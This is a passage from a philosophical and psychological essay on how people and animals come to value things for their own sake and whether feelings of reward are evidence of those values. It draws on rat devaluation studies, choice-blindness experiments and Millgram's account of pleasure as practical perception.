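The rats found the salt lever extremely attractive and chewed it, although it gave them nothing. But its attraction came and went with their need for salt, as you would expect if they cared about the lever only because of what it signalled. Strong attraction to a thing is therefore poor evidence that an animal values it for its own sake, even when the animal seems to enjoy the thing itself.

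Balleine's rats had to taste the food before they changed their behaviour, but Robinson and Berridge's rats didn't. Robinson and Berridge think this is because their rats were reacting to a signal, while Balleine's were choosing an action. A rat deciding whether to press a lever relies on its memory of how good the result was, and has to update that memory by tasting. Earlier experiments support this explanation, because rats short of salt often failed to work for it until they had tasted it again.

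The line between reacting and choosing isn't perfectly clear. Robinson and Berridge also cite rats that, when short of salt, pressed more on a lever that had given them salt before. And rats sometimes keep approaching a signal for sugar after they have stopped liking sugar. But evidently some of an animal's behaviour can reflect its current wants while some doesn't, so a researcher who watches only one kind of behaviour could easily misjudge what the animal wants.

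### From rats to people

Long before these experiments, John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that means can become ends. He thought money was no more desirable in itself than a heap of shiny pebbles. People first want it for what it buys, but they associate it so constantly with things they enjoy that many come to want it for itself, sometimes more than anything it could buy. He thought people could come to love virtue in the same way.

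In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport similarly argued that adult motives often become independent of whatever first gave rise to them. He called this functional autonomy. One of his examples was a sailor who came to love the sea while earning his living on it. He is now a wealthy banker who doesn't need a sailor's wages, but he longs for the sea as much as ever.

Conditioned reinforcement is an obvious candidate for the process Mill had in mind. Rigoli uses money as an example of something people might pursue because it leads to good things in most situations, but he has little evidence about money. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought that money motivates people especially strongly because it comes with so many different rewards, and experiments support this idea modestly at best. Rigoli suggests that money matters more to someone who has spent it in several towns' markets than to someone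 who has always used the same one, but researchers have not yet tested this properly.

Allport's sailor is harder to explain by conditioning alone. A rat gradually stops working for a light when food no longer follows it, but the sailor still loves the sea years after he stopped earning money from it. Rigoli points out that people largely keep the ethical values they acquire in childhood and adolescence, so perhaps learned ends last longer in people than in rats. Or the sailor's love of the sea may have lasted because he stays in his office. Like Parkinson and colleagues' rats after their illness, he has not had the chance to learn what the sea is like when nothing else comes with it.

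The devaluation test should be easier to use on people than on rats in one way, because you can tell a person that a currency is now worthless without her having to try to spend it. But it should also be harder, because she can think of new uses for a thing, as with the gold statue, so you can be less sure that you have spoiled every result she cared about. People's ends are also often abstract. Rigoli suggests that somebody whose family praised them for going to religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents might come to value tradition itself. He says this is speculation, and nobody knows how to extend the findings about a rat and a light to an idea like tradition.

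Some experiments have tested people directly. In a gambling task, people avoided options paired with a signal they had learned to associate with something unpleasant. Reed, in *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, found that when a reward lost its value, people's responses within a burst of activity changed more than how often they began one. Someone who has lost interest in a reward might therefore still start working for it about as often as before, and an observer could mistake this for valuing the work.

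The animal experiments suggest how the banker could test his longing for the sea. The wages that first drew him there are already worthless to him because he no longer needs them. But he may be remembering the sea as it was when he was young and poor, just as Balleine's full rats remembered food as it was when they were hungry. Like the nurse, he could try a few months of unpaid work and see whether he wants to stay on after the novelty wears off. If he does, that would be much better evidence that he values the sea for its own sake than the longing he feels at his desk.

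## Are feelings of reward evidence about one's own values?

Suppose the banker goes back to sea. After three months he will probably decide whether he values it for its own sake by noticing how he feels on deck. If he is cold and bored, he may say he thought he wanted this and was wrong. Wentworth and Lorell defend this reasoning in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. They propose that people have beliefs about their own values, and that the brain's reward signals are the evidence for those beliefs. They use "reward signal" to mean something a person can feel, such as enjoyment or disgust, not a number that an observer infers from the person's choices.

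Wentworth and Lorell distinguish between learning and learning about something. An animal learns whenever its behaviour adapts to its surroundings, and it can do this without any beliefs about what it values. The banker has such beliefs and can find out that they are wrong. What he says he wants, what he chooses and how blissful he feels at the moment are all evidence about his values, but Wentworth and Lorell don't use "values" to mean any of these.

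This answers their question about where evidence about values could come from, since an agent's feelings depend partly on its values. But the title of their article overstates what this shows. If the banker's feelings show that he values the sea, he has learned a fact about himself, and as Hume argued, such facts don't establish what anybody ought to value. So feelings might help an agent classify its values, but the miser can't learn from them what he ought to value.

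### The escamoles example

Escamoles are a Mexican dish of ant larvae. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a man tries them without knowing what they are, enjoys them, and comes to believe that they are good. When somebody tells him what he has eaten, he pictures himself chewing squirming larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers his estimate of how good they are. Somebody else then tells him that escamoles are very healthy. He feels nothing in particular, so there is no reward signal, but he raises his estimate because he already believes that health is valuable. How much he raises it depends on how far he trusts the speaker.

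Later he thinks about his disgust. He knows that he automatically recoils from putting insects in his mouth, so he might well have felt disgusted even if he valued the dish. He therefore discounts the disgust and partly restores his estimate, although the thought of larvae may still disgust him.

Statisticians call this last step "explaining away". Suppose the pavement is wet in the morning, and the cause could be rain or a sprinkler that comes on at random. If you learn that the sprinkler was on, you have less reason to think it rained.

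Some invented numbers show how much difference the step can make. Let the man start with a probability of 0.5 that he values the dish. Suppose he would feel disgust with probability 0.3 if he valued it and 0.8 if he didn't. Once he feels disgusted, the probability that he values it is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27.

Then he remembers his aversion to insects, which would cause disgust with probability 0.9 all by itself. If the two causes work independently, he escapes disgust only when both fail to produce it. That has a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 if he values the dish and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 if he doesn't, so he feels disgust with probability 0.93 or 0.98. The probability that he values the dish is now

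0.93 / (0.93 + 0.98) ≈ 0.49.

So his disgust is almost no evidence about his values. Eating escamoles ten more times wouldn't help much, because the same aversion would explain his disgust every time.

### Can a feeling tell an end from a means?

The man's estimate covers everything good about escamoles. It combines their taste, which he may enjoy for its own sake, with their effect on his health, which would stop counting if the health claim turned out to be false. One reader of the article suggested that he doesn't value escamoles for their own sake, only a flavour and texture they happen to have.

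Perhaps he could tell ends from means by asking which of his updates came with a feeling. He felt pleasure at the taste but nothing at the news about health. Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* describes a simple theory of this kind, on which reward corresponds roughly to intrinsic value and expected future reward to instrumental value. Ordering an ice cream, for example, brings little reward because you still have to wait for it.

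But plenty of people enjoy ordering. A learned means can feel good too, as conditioned reinforcers apparently do for rats. Suppose the nurse would be pleased on payday with probability 0.9 whether she valued money for its own sake or wanted it only for the house. Then being pleased shouldn't change her opinion about why she values it. The lack of a feeling also doesn't show that something is only a means. Someone who valued health for its own sake might easily feel nothing when hearing a fact about larvae.

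Her feelings would be better evidence about her values if she knew that the usual results couldn't follow. If the hospital paid her twice by mistake and she knew she had to return the second payment, a thrill at seeing the larger balance couldn't come from thinking of the spare room. But it might still be left over from other paydays, like the boy's excitement at the ice-cream chime, so she would need to see whether it lasted.

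### Which feelings count?

A reader asked Wentworth and Lorell about a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts somebody but doesn't want to hurt people, and so avoids it. If reward is evidence of value, he seems to have a lot of evidence that he values hurting people. They reply that he can explain this evidence away because he is quite sure that his brain is wired to enjoy causing pain, so he would feel the pleasure whether or not he valued hurting people.

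This reply explains how he can be unmoved by his own pleasure, but only if he already knows that his wiring isn't one of his values. Another sadist with the same wiring might say that he does value hurting people, and that the wiring is how he came to value it. The man who ate escamoles has a milder version of this problem. If he can dismiss his disgust because it is automatic, he could presumably dismiss his enjoyment of the first mouthful too, since people don't decide what tastes good to them.

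Another reader supported this point with the example of a woman who loves singing but finds it meaningless while she is ill. She can say that the illness is interfering with her feelings, or that she values singing only when she is healthy. Both descriptions fit everything she has felt, and the reader couldn't see how more evidence would decide between them.

Wentworth and Lorell answer that this kind of uncertainty is normal. They compare it to estimating the temperature of a gas in a simple model where temperature sets how widely the particles' speeds vary. Even someone who knew every particle's velocity would still be slightly unsure of the temperature. Similarly, two people with much the same feelings could reach different conclusions about their values because they started with different assumptions.

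If anything, the comparison makes the sadists' position look worse. With enough particles, two physicists who start with very different guesses about the temperature will agree almost exactly. But the two sadists could feel the same pleasure a thousand times without getting closer to agreement, because they disagree about whether that pleasure is evidence at all.

The first sadist may have other feelings to use as evidence, however. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's next article pointed out that a thing can seem good to someone while the thought of pursuing it seems bad. He will then describe the urge as intrusive. If the thought of pursuing it also seems good, he will say he wants it. Some people who take a drug say it hijacks them, but others say it is awesome and plan to take it again. Wentworth and Lorell accept this and say that a person can estimate one value for the thing and another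 for pursuing it himself.

That is an improvement, because it gives the sadist a reason to dismiss his pleasure. He is repelled by the idea of being cruel, and that repulsion is also a feeling. But the same reader thinks people may disown an urge for social reasons. A man raised among people who despise idleness might feel ashamed whenever he enjoys an afternoon in a hammock, and it isn't obvious that he should trust the shame more than the enjoyment.

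### Real like a fictional character

If a person's values are neither her choices nor her feelings, what are her beliefs about her values describing? Wentworth and Lorell give their answer in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024). In their example, a television shows a strange object, which they call a squirgle. A computer program generated the video, so the squirgle doesn't exist. Yet a viewer can recognise it when it comes back into view, predict that a shiny spot will still be there, and discover a scratch she had missed. Readers can likewise learn things about Harry Potter, and be wrong about him, though he doesn't exist.

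Wentworth and Lorell think human values are real in this sense, with reward signals as the screen. A person has values to the extent that you can summarize a great many of her reward signals compactly by supposing that one consistent set of values produced them. They admit that this is an empirical claim. If people's reward signals turned out too disorderly for any such summary, a sceptic who said there was nothing to learn about would be right.

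If feelings of reward are evidence about a person's values, they can help distinguish a change in those values from a discovery about them. When a woman has a child, her body starts to give her different reward signals. Her earlier feelings fit one set of values and her later feelings fit another, so her values have changed. A man who thinks he wants power may find that he is too squeamish to step on other people to get it. If he would have been just as squeamish ten years ago, his values haven't changed and he was mistaken about them. A drug rush is more like a malfunction in the reward signal, as when the left half of a television screen suddenly turns blue. You know that televisions break in this way, so you don't conclude that half the squirgle on the screen has become a blue square.

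One reader objected to the second case, arguing that someone who tries a thing and is disappointed has learned about the thing, not about his values, and that when a teenager grows out of an ideal, his values have changed. On this view, asking whether you always liked escamoles before you tasted them is like asking whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. Wentworth and Lorell's test at least provides an answer to whether the teenager's values changed, if he can accurately recall how he felt at fifteen.

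The test can also help distinguish ends from means. A reader brought up the rats that found salt disgusting until their bodies ran short of it. You could say that the rats' values changed, or that they had always valued keeping their bodies in balance and salt was a means to that. Wentworth and Lorell reply that the better description is whichever sums up the rats' reward signals more compactly. In general, a short list of ends, plus facts about what leads to them, should be more compact than a list of everything that has ever felt good. If the banker's happy memories of the sea all involve the same four friends, and he was just as happy with them ashore, the sea probably isn't one of his ends.

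The method can't settle every case, though. He would have the same feelings on every voyage whether he values the sea or the pleasure he gets from it, so he couldn't tell which he values from any record of his feelings. He would learn more by asking himself whether he would accept the pleasure without the sea, as Nozick asked people to do.

### Choosing one's own rewards

Another reader imagined a woman whose brain stops producing reward signals. She feels no excitement or disgust, but she has a device that lets her program rewards back in. She could restore her old pleasure in solving problems, or invent reactions that nobody has ever had. The reader thought her life wouldn't become pointless, and that she would use her values to decide what to feel. If so, her values can't ultimately depend on her feelings, and she can hardly treat feelings she programmed herself as evidence about her values.

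Wentworth and Lorell compare her to an engineer who runs a messaging service. The messages live in a database, and a faster system keeps copies. If the database is wiped, the engineer can restore it from the copies, but the database is still normally the authority on what people wrote. Similarly, the woman can rebuild her rewards from her memory of what she used to value. Wentworth and Lorell add that a mind that had never had any values or rewards would have no reason to program in one set of rewards rather than another.

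This works well if such cases are as rare as they suggest. But people often set out to change what they enjoy. A man who hates running may decide that he ought to be a runner, and train himself to like it with good music and a cake at the end. Two years later he loves it. By Wentworth and Lorell's own reasoning he should explain most of that love away, because the training would have produced it whether or not he valued running before. Looking only at how he feels now, he might conclude that running had been one of his values all along. (He may well value it now, which is a separate question.)

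### Values in the questions people ask

Before people can choose, they have to divide up the possibilities. When you plan tomorrow, you might ask whether to work or relax, or you might ask whether to stay in or go out, and which question you ask may change what you do. Aronowitz argues that some of people's values lie in how they divide up the possibilities, so they would miss these values if they looked only at their feelings of reward.

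Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha now thinks, feels and talks like a secular person. But she still counts each new day from sunset, sets the Sabbath apart from the rest of the week, and plans her lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent and still partly values her old way of life, whereas most people would say that her values have changed but her habits of thought have not yet.

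Aronowitz imagines a robot designed to escape from hedge mazes quickly, with the simplest map that will do the job. You could guess the robot's goal from its map, since a robot for trimming hedges would need to know how tall they are. But the map only reflects a goal that the designer had already chosen, whereas people's ways of dividing up the world have many other sources. For example, Gerwien and von Stutterheim found that French speakers watching a video were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when something changed direction, in line with how the two languages use verbs of motion. Since you couldn't work out people's divisions from their current rewards, Aronowitz concludes that the divisions are part of what people value and don't merely reflect it.

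The French speakers are a problem for this conclusion. Their divisions don't come from their rewards either, but it would be strange to say they value changes of direction more than Germans do. Masha's question about meat and dairy did come from something she once cared about deeply, but any old habit might have started that way. If she would eat a cheeseburger without hesitating, it seems more natural to say she used to care about the rule and still has the habit. Aronowitz also says she could find no experiments on whether people's past values still affect how they divide up possibilities.

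Aronowitz is more persuasive about what people fail to ask. Hamza always picks whichever option seems best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double glazing, although he knows that the coating on the glass matters far more for birds. Doing this once could be an oversight. But if he never thinks of the distinctions that matter for birds, Aronowitz would say that he only half cares about birds, however warmly he feels about them. The same criticism applies to a father who adores his children but never wonders how they get home from school.

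So the questions a person asks are another kind of evidence about what she cares about, and she can collect it without examining her feelings. But they are weak evidence of whether she values something for its own sake. A diabetic may sort every food in the shop by sugar content only because she wants to stay well.

Aronowitz also hopes to show how a person could have a reason to change an end. In her example, Zaid doesn't care about birds, but he spends so much time with his bird-loving brother that he starts to notice birds and plan around them. She thinks he has some reason to start caring about them, because that would make his outlook more coherent, though she isn't sure readers will find this intuitive. But Zaid could become just as coherent by dropping the habit. And coherence gives the miser, who prices everything in gold, no reason to change, because his outlook is already perfectly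 coherent.

### How well do people predict their feelings?

The banker has not gone back to sea yet, so he can only guess how he would feel. Gilbert, Wilson and other psychologists have studied such guesses, which they call affective forecasts.

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked students to rate their general happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 who had never been through a break-up predicted they would be at 3.89 two months after one. The 36 students who had broken up with someone in the past two months were at 5.42, and those whose break-ups were further back were at 5.46. Both figures were slightly higher than the 5.27 of students who had never had a break-up, though the difference could be chance. Predictions about new relationships were more accurate. Single students expected to be at 5.79 six months into one, and students in relationships were at 5.91 or 5.71,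 depending on how long the relationship had lasted.

Some of the students may have been glad to end their relationships, so Gilbert and colleagues also studied academics, who almost never want to be refused a permanent post. Assistant professors predicted an average happiness of 3.42 over the first five years after a refusal. Those who had been refused reported an average of 4.71, but there were only seven of them. Those who got the post averaged 5.24 in the first five years, below the predicted 5.90. In both studies, different people made the predictions and reported the outcomes, so the results show errors in group averages, not in individuals' predictions.

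One reason for such errors is that people think about the event and forget what else will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine how they will feel after a big win and leave out their deadlines at work. Another reason, which the title of the 1998 paper refers to, is that people don't realise how good they are at making the best of a bad outcome. After a break-up, for example, someone may soon decide that their partner was never right for them.

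The banker should therefore be suspicious if he imagines years of joy at sea. But these results don't show that people are wrong about what they value. A widow may be reasonably cheerful a year after her husband's death, but that doesn't mean she hadn't loved him for his own sake. General happiness reflects how a whole life is going, so it can recover from the loss of something that mattered. The errors in the forecasts were also mostly about how strong or lasting a feeling would be, which matters less to someone who only wants to know whether she would mind losing a thing at all.

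### Do people know why they chose?

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed raises the figure to no more than 26%.

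The others explained choices they had never made. Independent raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people even mentioned features that only the rejected face had. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports similar results with jam and tea. The experimenters secretly switched the samples before people tasted or smelled their choice again. People noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

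If this is right, a nurse who says she chose nursing because she loves caring for people could be making that up without knowing it. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to doubt that people are so blind to their own choices. The researchers had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and switched eight of each person's choices. People mentioned 56% of the switches straight away. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet. Counting both stages, people identified 92% of the switches, and they rarely picked a pair that hadn't been switched. Their pupils also widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they mentioned it.

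Grassi and colleagues estimate that up to 33 of the 41 participants noticed switches that they didn't report. Ten people never mentioned a switch during the task, and nine of them later said they had thought the switches were part of the experiment. Switches were easier to notice than in the original study, because the pictures stayed on the screen for five seconds and there was no sleight of hand. The original 13% detection rate may therefore be partly real. An earlier experiment also suggests that people keep their first judgements after the trick. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) altered people's ratings of faces by three points out of ten. People missed about 41% of the changes, but when they later tried to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered number in only 3% of trials.

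On the other hand, eight of the ten silent people in Grassi and colleagues' experiment said that they had given reasons for choosing a picture they knew they had turned down. People can evidently produce a plausible reason on demand, whether or not it was theirs. Doing so may also change what they like. According to Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, studies have found that people like the rejected option more just after somebody presents it as their choice. The nurse would notice if somebody told her she had chosen a different career. But her reasons for nursing are much harder to check than which photograph someone chose, and she has been giving those reasons to people for twenty years.

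### Wanting without liking

Wentworth and Lorell don't say exactly which brain signal they mean by reward. They refer vaguely to the mesocorticolimbic circuit, a set of connected regions that rely on the chemical dopamine. This is a poor choice if the psychologist Kent Berridge is right. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he argues that these regions produce a pull towards a thing, which he calls "wanting". He distinguishes this pull from the pleasure of getting the thing, which he calls "liking", and from a considered desire for it.

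The three usually occur together, but they can also occur separately. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes experiments in which raising rats' dopamine made them run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it, but changing their dopamine didn't reliably alter how much they seemed to like it. Berridge cites cocaine users who worked for infusions and preferred them to salt water, even when the dose was too weak for them to feel anything. He thinks addiction can consist of excessive "wanting" that the addict neither enjoys nor endorses.

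He also describes an experiment in which thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. After happy faces they poured themselves more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and were willing to pay more for it. After angry faces they did the opposite. Their ratings of their mood didn't change in either case. So a signal can change how strongly somebody pursues a thing without her feeling it, and she can't use a signal she doesn't feel as evidence.

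Edmund Rolls doesn't separate wanting from liking so sharply. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he proposes that whatever makes something a goal for an animal also makes it pleasant to get. He thinks this is efficient because evolution then has to specify each goal only once. He connects "wanting" with the way animals learn to approach signals of a reward. If he is right, what a person feels drawn to and what she enjoys should normally be evidence of the same goals, and the pull she feels is most likely to mislead her when a learned signal triggers it.

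The banker's longing at his desk is a pull of this kind, and a photograph of a harbour may be enough to trigger it. If he does go back to sailing, he will have to be careful how he checks whether he enjoys it, because Berridge reports that paying attention to a pleasure can make it fade. If he asks himself every hour whether he is happy yet, he may spoil a voyage he would otherwise have loved. He would probably do better to sail and write down each evening how the day had been, before he starts to remember it as better than it was.

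## Can experience show that something is worth wanting for its own sake?

The banker's notes on each day's sailing could show him whether he values being at sea. The philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks such experiences can also show whether a thing is worth valuing. In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993), he argues that pleasure helps us decide what to want, much as seeing helps us decide what to believe. On his view, somebody who enjoys a thing judges it desirable without inferring this from anything else she thinks. She may be wrong, as people sometimes are about what they see, but her judgement is still evidence that the thing is desirable.

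Millgram starts from the worry that chains of reasons like Hume's end in desires that nothing justifies, which look no better than whims. He points out that we justify beliefs by other beliefs, and that chain has to end too. Yet few people conclude that all their beliefs are arbitrary, because some come from observation. He thinks desires can also rest on something like observation.

### Michelle and Pat

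His main example is an acquaintance called Michelle, who worked for a company that supplied offices with indoor plants. One tree had lost nearly all its leaves, and she tried to revive it because replacing it would be expensive for her employer. She pruned it, cleared away the dead material, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone. The tree recovered, and she found this "a big thrill". She concluded that she likes using her skill and persistence to bring living things back to health, which became a new aim for her, and that her next job would involve looking after them.

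Pat worked as a waitress in New York while pursuing a career as a dancer. She began each job with enthusiasm but soon came to hate it, fought with the boss and lost the job. Each job lasted less time than the one before. She couldn't pay her rent or run her errands. At one point she realised, "I'm crying all the time, so I must not be doing the right thing." Finally, on the first day of another job, she quit before taking an order. She went to work for an architect and danced in the evenings.

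Pat noticed that other things in her life were going well, which suggests that waitressing caused her misery, rather than something like depression, which might have made any job unbearable. She learned that the work was bad for her in itself, whatever it paid. She didn't learn that one of her ends was a mistake, because she had only ever waitressed to support herself. So experience can apparently be evidence that something is bad in itself, as well as evidence that something is good in itself.

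### Looking in the refrigerator

Millgram compares wanting something with believing that there is milk in the refrigerator. The comparison has four steps:

1. If you believe there is milk in the refrigerator, you are committed to its really being there. If you want something, you are committed to its being desirable. It is hard to make sense of a man who says he wants a thing but expects no good to come of it for anybody.
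2. In practice, your belief leads you to expect that you will see milk if you open the door. Your desire usually leads you to expect that you won't be horribly disappointed if you get what you want.
3. When you open the door, you simply come to believe that the milk is there. You don't infer it from other beliefs, although you would need to know what milk cartons look like. When you get what you wanted, you likewise find it desirable or you don't.
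4. Seeing the milk gives you a feeling of conviction, which you may notice only when somebody asks how you know. Finding something desirable as you experience it also involves a feeling, and that feeling is pleasure.

Millgram uses "pleasure" to mean mainly the eagerness of somebody whose work is going well, not a particular sensation. Such a person may be too absorbed to notice that she is enjoying the work. Displeasure is the opposite, when you have to force yourself to go on.

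According to the no-feedback argument, someone who values a thing for its own sake predicts nothing about what it will lead to. Millgram can accept that. But in step 2 she makes a different prediction, about how she will find the thing when she gets it, and experience can prove her wrong. (Balleine's rats had to make a similar discovery about food by eating it when they were full.)

### From one tree to other living things

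Michelle went from enjoying the recovery of one tree to wanting to care for living things in general. Millgram calls this kind of step practical induction, and he defended it in his 1997 book *Practical Induction*. *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, Buckareff's review of the book, gives the example of a man who has drunk many pints of Guinness. Each pint was worth drinking, so he concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. Just as ordinary induction takes us from facts about some crows to a claim about all crows, practical induction takes us from particular things that were worth doing to a general view about what is worth doing.

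It can go wrong in the same ways. Perhaps Michelle enjoyed the challenge and would have been just as happy mending a clock. Or perhaps she enjoyed proving to her boss that the tree wasn't dead. She could find out by mending a clock, or by looking after some plants that nobody had given up on.

In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram recommends trying out the parts of a big goal that might disappoint you before you pursue the whole thing. Someone who dreams of owning a vineyard could spend a wet February pruning vines for somebody else. Millgram himself became a philosopher because he wanted to solve problems permanently, so that others could build on the solutions. He came to think that philosophy has no permanent solutions, because other philosophers take every one apart. But he found both solving problems and taking apart other people's solutions enormously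 rewarding, because he understood the problems so much better afterwards. He had found a new end while pursuing one that disappointed him.

He thinks people have to learn their ends this way because they keep inventing new kinds of work. A migrating bird can manage with a built-in desire to fly south when winter is coming. But natural selection couldn't have built in the concerns a chemist needs, or those the same person needs after leaving chemistry to organise a factory floor.

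### Did Michelle only find a new means to pleasure?

A hedonist can describe Michelle's case without supposing that she gained a new end. On this account, she always wanted pleasure and learned by ordinary induction that reviving trees gives it to her. Buckareff explains that a rule Gilbert Harman proposed favours this description. Harman thought that if we can reach a conclusion by reasoning about facts alone, we shouldn't suppose that we reached it by reasoning about what to do. The Guinness drinker can predict from past pints that he will enjoy the next one. If he already wants a beer he will enjoy, that prediction is enough to explain why he wants a Guinness.

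Millgram replies that Michelle says she wants to tend trees, which is different from wanting to get pleasure by tending them. What she says is only weak evidence, because people can be wrong about their own reasons. His main reply compares pleasure to the feeling of conviction. People who look into a question usually end up with more and firmer convictions, but they were after the truth and used their feelings of conviction as a guide to it. Similarly, people who choose well usually end up with more pleasure, but they may be using it as a guide to what is desirable. Millgram would eventually stop being friends with someone whose company he no longer enjoyed, but he doesn't keep his friends merely for the enjoyment. Its absence would make him wonder whether something was wrong with the friendship.

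Millgram also thinks that anyone who sought pleasure without caring whether it was a reliable guide to what is desirable would defeat himself. Suppose you can't help believing well-groomed young men with attaché cases. If you looked for such men just to acquire convictions, you would know why you found them convincing, and they would soon stop convincing you. Millgram thinks that pleasures similarly turn hollow once we believe they have nothing to do with what is desirable, and that hollow pleasures don't last.

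This seems true of some pleasures. You won't enjoy praise much if you know that somebody paid for it. But you can go on enjoying a hot bath while thinking that its only merit is that it is pleasant. Millgram considers a similar case, a man who wants chocolate cake for the pleasure of eating it. He says that the man wants certain sensations, and that the man's pleasure is his judgement that those sensations are desirable. This view is consistent, but it isn't much of a threat to hedonism, because wanting sensations that you will enjoy is close to what most people mean by wanting pleasure.

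In his book, Millgram adds that the hedonist's description works only if Michelle already had a desire that her discovery about trees could serve. People who take up a new kind of activity often have no such desire, because they couldn't have known what they would find. The hedonist will say that everybody desires pleasure, and that any discovery could serve that desire. Millgram is suspicious of desires that philosophers introduce in this way. Suppose a woman sets out to buy a blender and decides on a food processor instead. We could say that she wanted a glitzy kitchen gadget all along. If she then buys expensive spices instead, we have to say that she really wanted excitement in the kitchen. We can always save the theory by attributing a vaguer desire to her, but then nothing she did could count against it.

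Buckareff isn't sure that Millgram has answered the objection, because at least some conclusions of practical induction still look like predictions. For example, "I'll enjoy the next pint" is a claim about the future and not yet a decision to drink the pint.

Michelle could test the hedonist's description herself. Suppose a colleague had secretly swapped the dying tree for a healthy one and let her believe she had saved it. She would have felt the same thrill. If she would be upset to learn the truth, she wanted something besides the thrill. But this test would only show what she values, whereas Millgram also claims that her pleasure is evidence that tending trees is worth valuing.

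### What is pleasure evidence of?

A drug addict's pleasure seems to be a very poor guide to what is desirable. Millgram accepts this, but replies that our eyes are fallible too. Magicians and pickpockets can fool them, but nobody concludes that we should stop relying on them.

We can expose a magician's trick by looking from another angle, but it is less clear how we know that the addict's pleasure has misled him. People usually point to the drug's effects on his health, work and family, but his pleasure was never a judgement about those consequences. Perhaps he was right that the high was good in itself, and his mistake was to ignore the harm it would do him. If so, addiction doesn't show that pleasure is a bad guide to intrinsic value, or how we would find out if it were.

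When you see milk, the milk helps explain why you see it. But a sceptic can object that Michelle's upbringing and biology might completely explain why she enjoys reviving trees, whether or not it is worth doing. This applies Harman's objection about the burning cat to pleasure.

Millgram would say that the sceptic is asking too much, because nobody can step outside their own beliefs to compare them with the world. We check what we see against our other beliefs and against what we see when we look again. Michelle can likewise check whether she still enjoys the work on the fifth tree, or on a day when nobody praises her for it. She can discover this way that one thrill misled her. But if she enjoys the work on all five trees, the sceptic can say that she has only discovered a stable taste.

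People appear to agree less about what is enjoyable than about whether there is milk, which makes enjoyment look like weaker evidence of what is worth wanting for its own sake. Millgram thinks the contrast is smaller than it seems. People sometimes disagree about what they see, too. He and some of his friends think that an actress in a Pedro Almodóvar film looks like a Picasso, but others can't see it, and he isn't willing to insist that they are wrong. People's pleasures are also similar enough to support large industries. Where they do differ, he says, different things may be desirable for different people.

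Differences in circumstances plausibly explain many disagreements about what is pleasant. A noisy party may be good for one sister and bad for the other. But if we explained every disagreement this way, nobody's pleasure could ever be mistaken, and pleasure would no longer be much like seeing. Millgram doesn't want to go that far, so he needs a way to tell when two people's circumstances differ and when one of them is wrong, but he offers no general test.

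How much Michelle has learned therefore depends on what makes things valuable. If Street is right that value ultimately depends on the attitudes of valuers, Michelle's pleasure is fairly good evidence that tending trees is worthwhile for her. A realist like Moore would still ask why her pleasure should be evidence of a value that is independent of her attitudes.

### Ends nobody will live to experience

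Some people want things that can happen only after they die. A woman who wants her city to be at peace in two hundred years will not live to enjoy it or be disappointed.

Millgram allows for this, because he doesn't think wanting something always involves expecting to enjoy it. He believes that the earth goes round the sun without expecting it to look that way, and he may think a policy is for the best while expecting to see only its unfortunate side effects. In cases like these we have to rely on inference. The woman can generalise from the peaceful and violent years she has lived through, and from times when she may have been glad to see strangers safe though it made no difference to her. She can also ask people who have lived through a war, since Millgram thinks we can learn what matters from testimony as well as from our own experience.

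This works less well for ends that are unlike anything people have experienced. A man who wants people to remember him after his death could try being famous while he is alive. But he would be there to enjoy it, so he would learn little about whether fame is worth having after he dies, and nobody else can tell him either.

### Boredom

People who get what they want are sometimes delighted at first and bored later. This seems to be a problem for Millgram. If you look in the refrigerator twenty times and see milk each time, you become more certain it is there, but if you drink twenty cups, you enjoy the last much less than the first.

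Millgram replies that the twentieth cup really is less desirable. He compares this to requesting account records from a bank that charges three dollars for each one. Each record shows less money than the last, and each is correct. He adds that repetition doesn't always dull a pleasure. People often enjoy wine or an unfamiliar cuisine much more with practice.

If pleasure can be evidence for an end, boredom might be evidence against one, but philosophers disagree about what boredom is evidence of. Harry Frankfurt, who wrote *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, thinks that people need final ends, things they value for their own sake, to stay engaged with life. *Boredom and the Divided Mind* (Yao 2015) quotes him as saying that when we are bored we don't care about what is in front of us, and that our attention and energy weaken as a result. He also thinks that we don't have to see value in a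 thing before we love it, because loving it gives it value for us. If he is right, when someone stops caring about an end, it loses the value that her caring gave it, and she hasn't discovered that it lacked value all along.

Yao points out that if interest alone made things valuable, being incapable of boredom would always make a person's life better. She finds the idea of being like that unsettling. John Rawls imagined a mathematician who enjoys counting blades of grass in park squares. If he were never bored by it, we would suspect that he was thinking about something else or hadn't noticed how dull it was. Yao agrees with Bernard Williams that boredom can be almost like perception, so that a person can be right or wrong to be bored.

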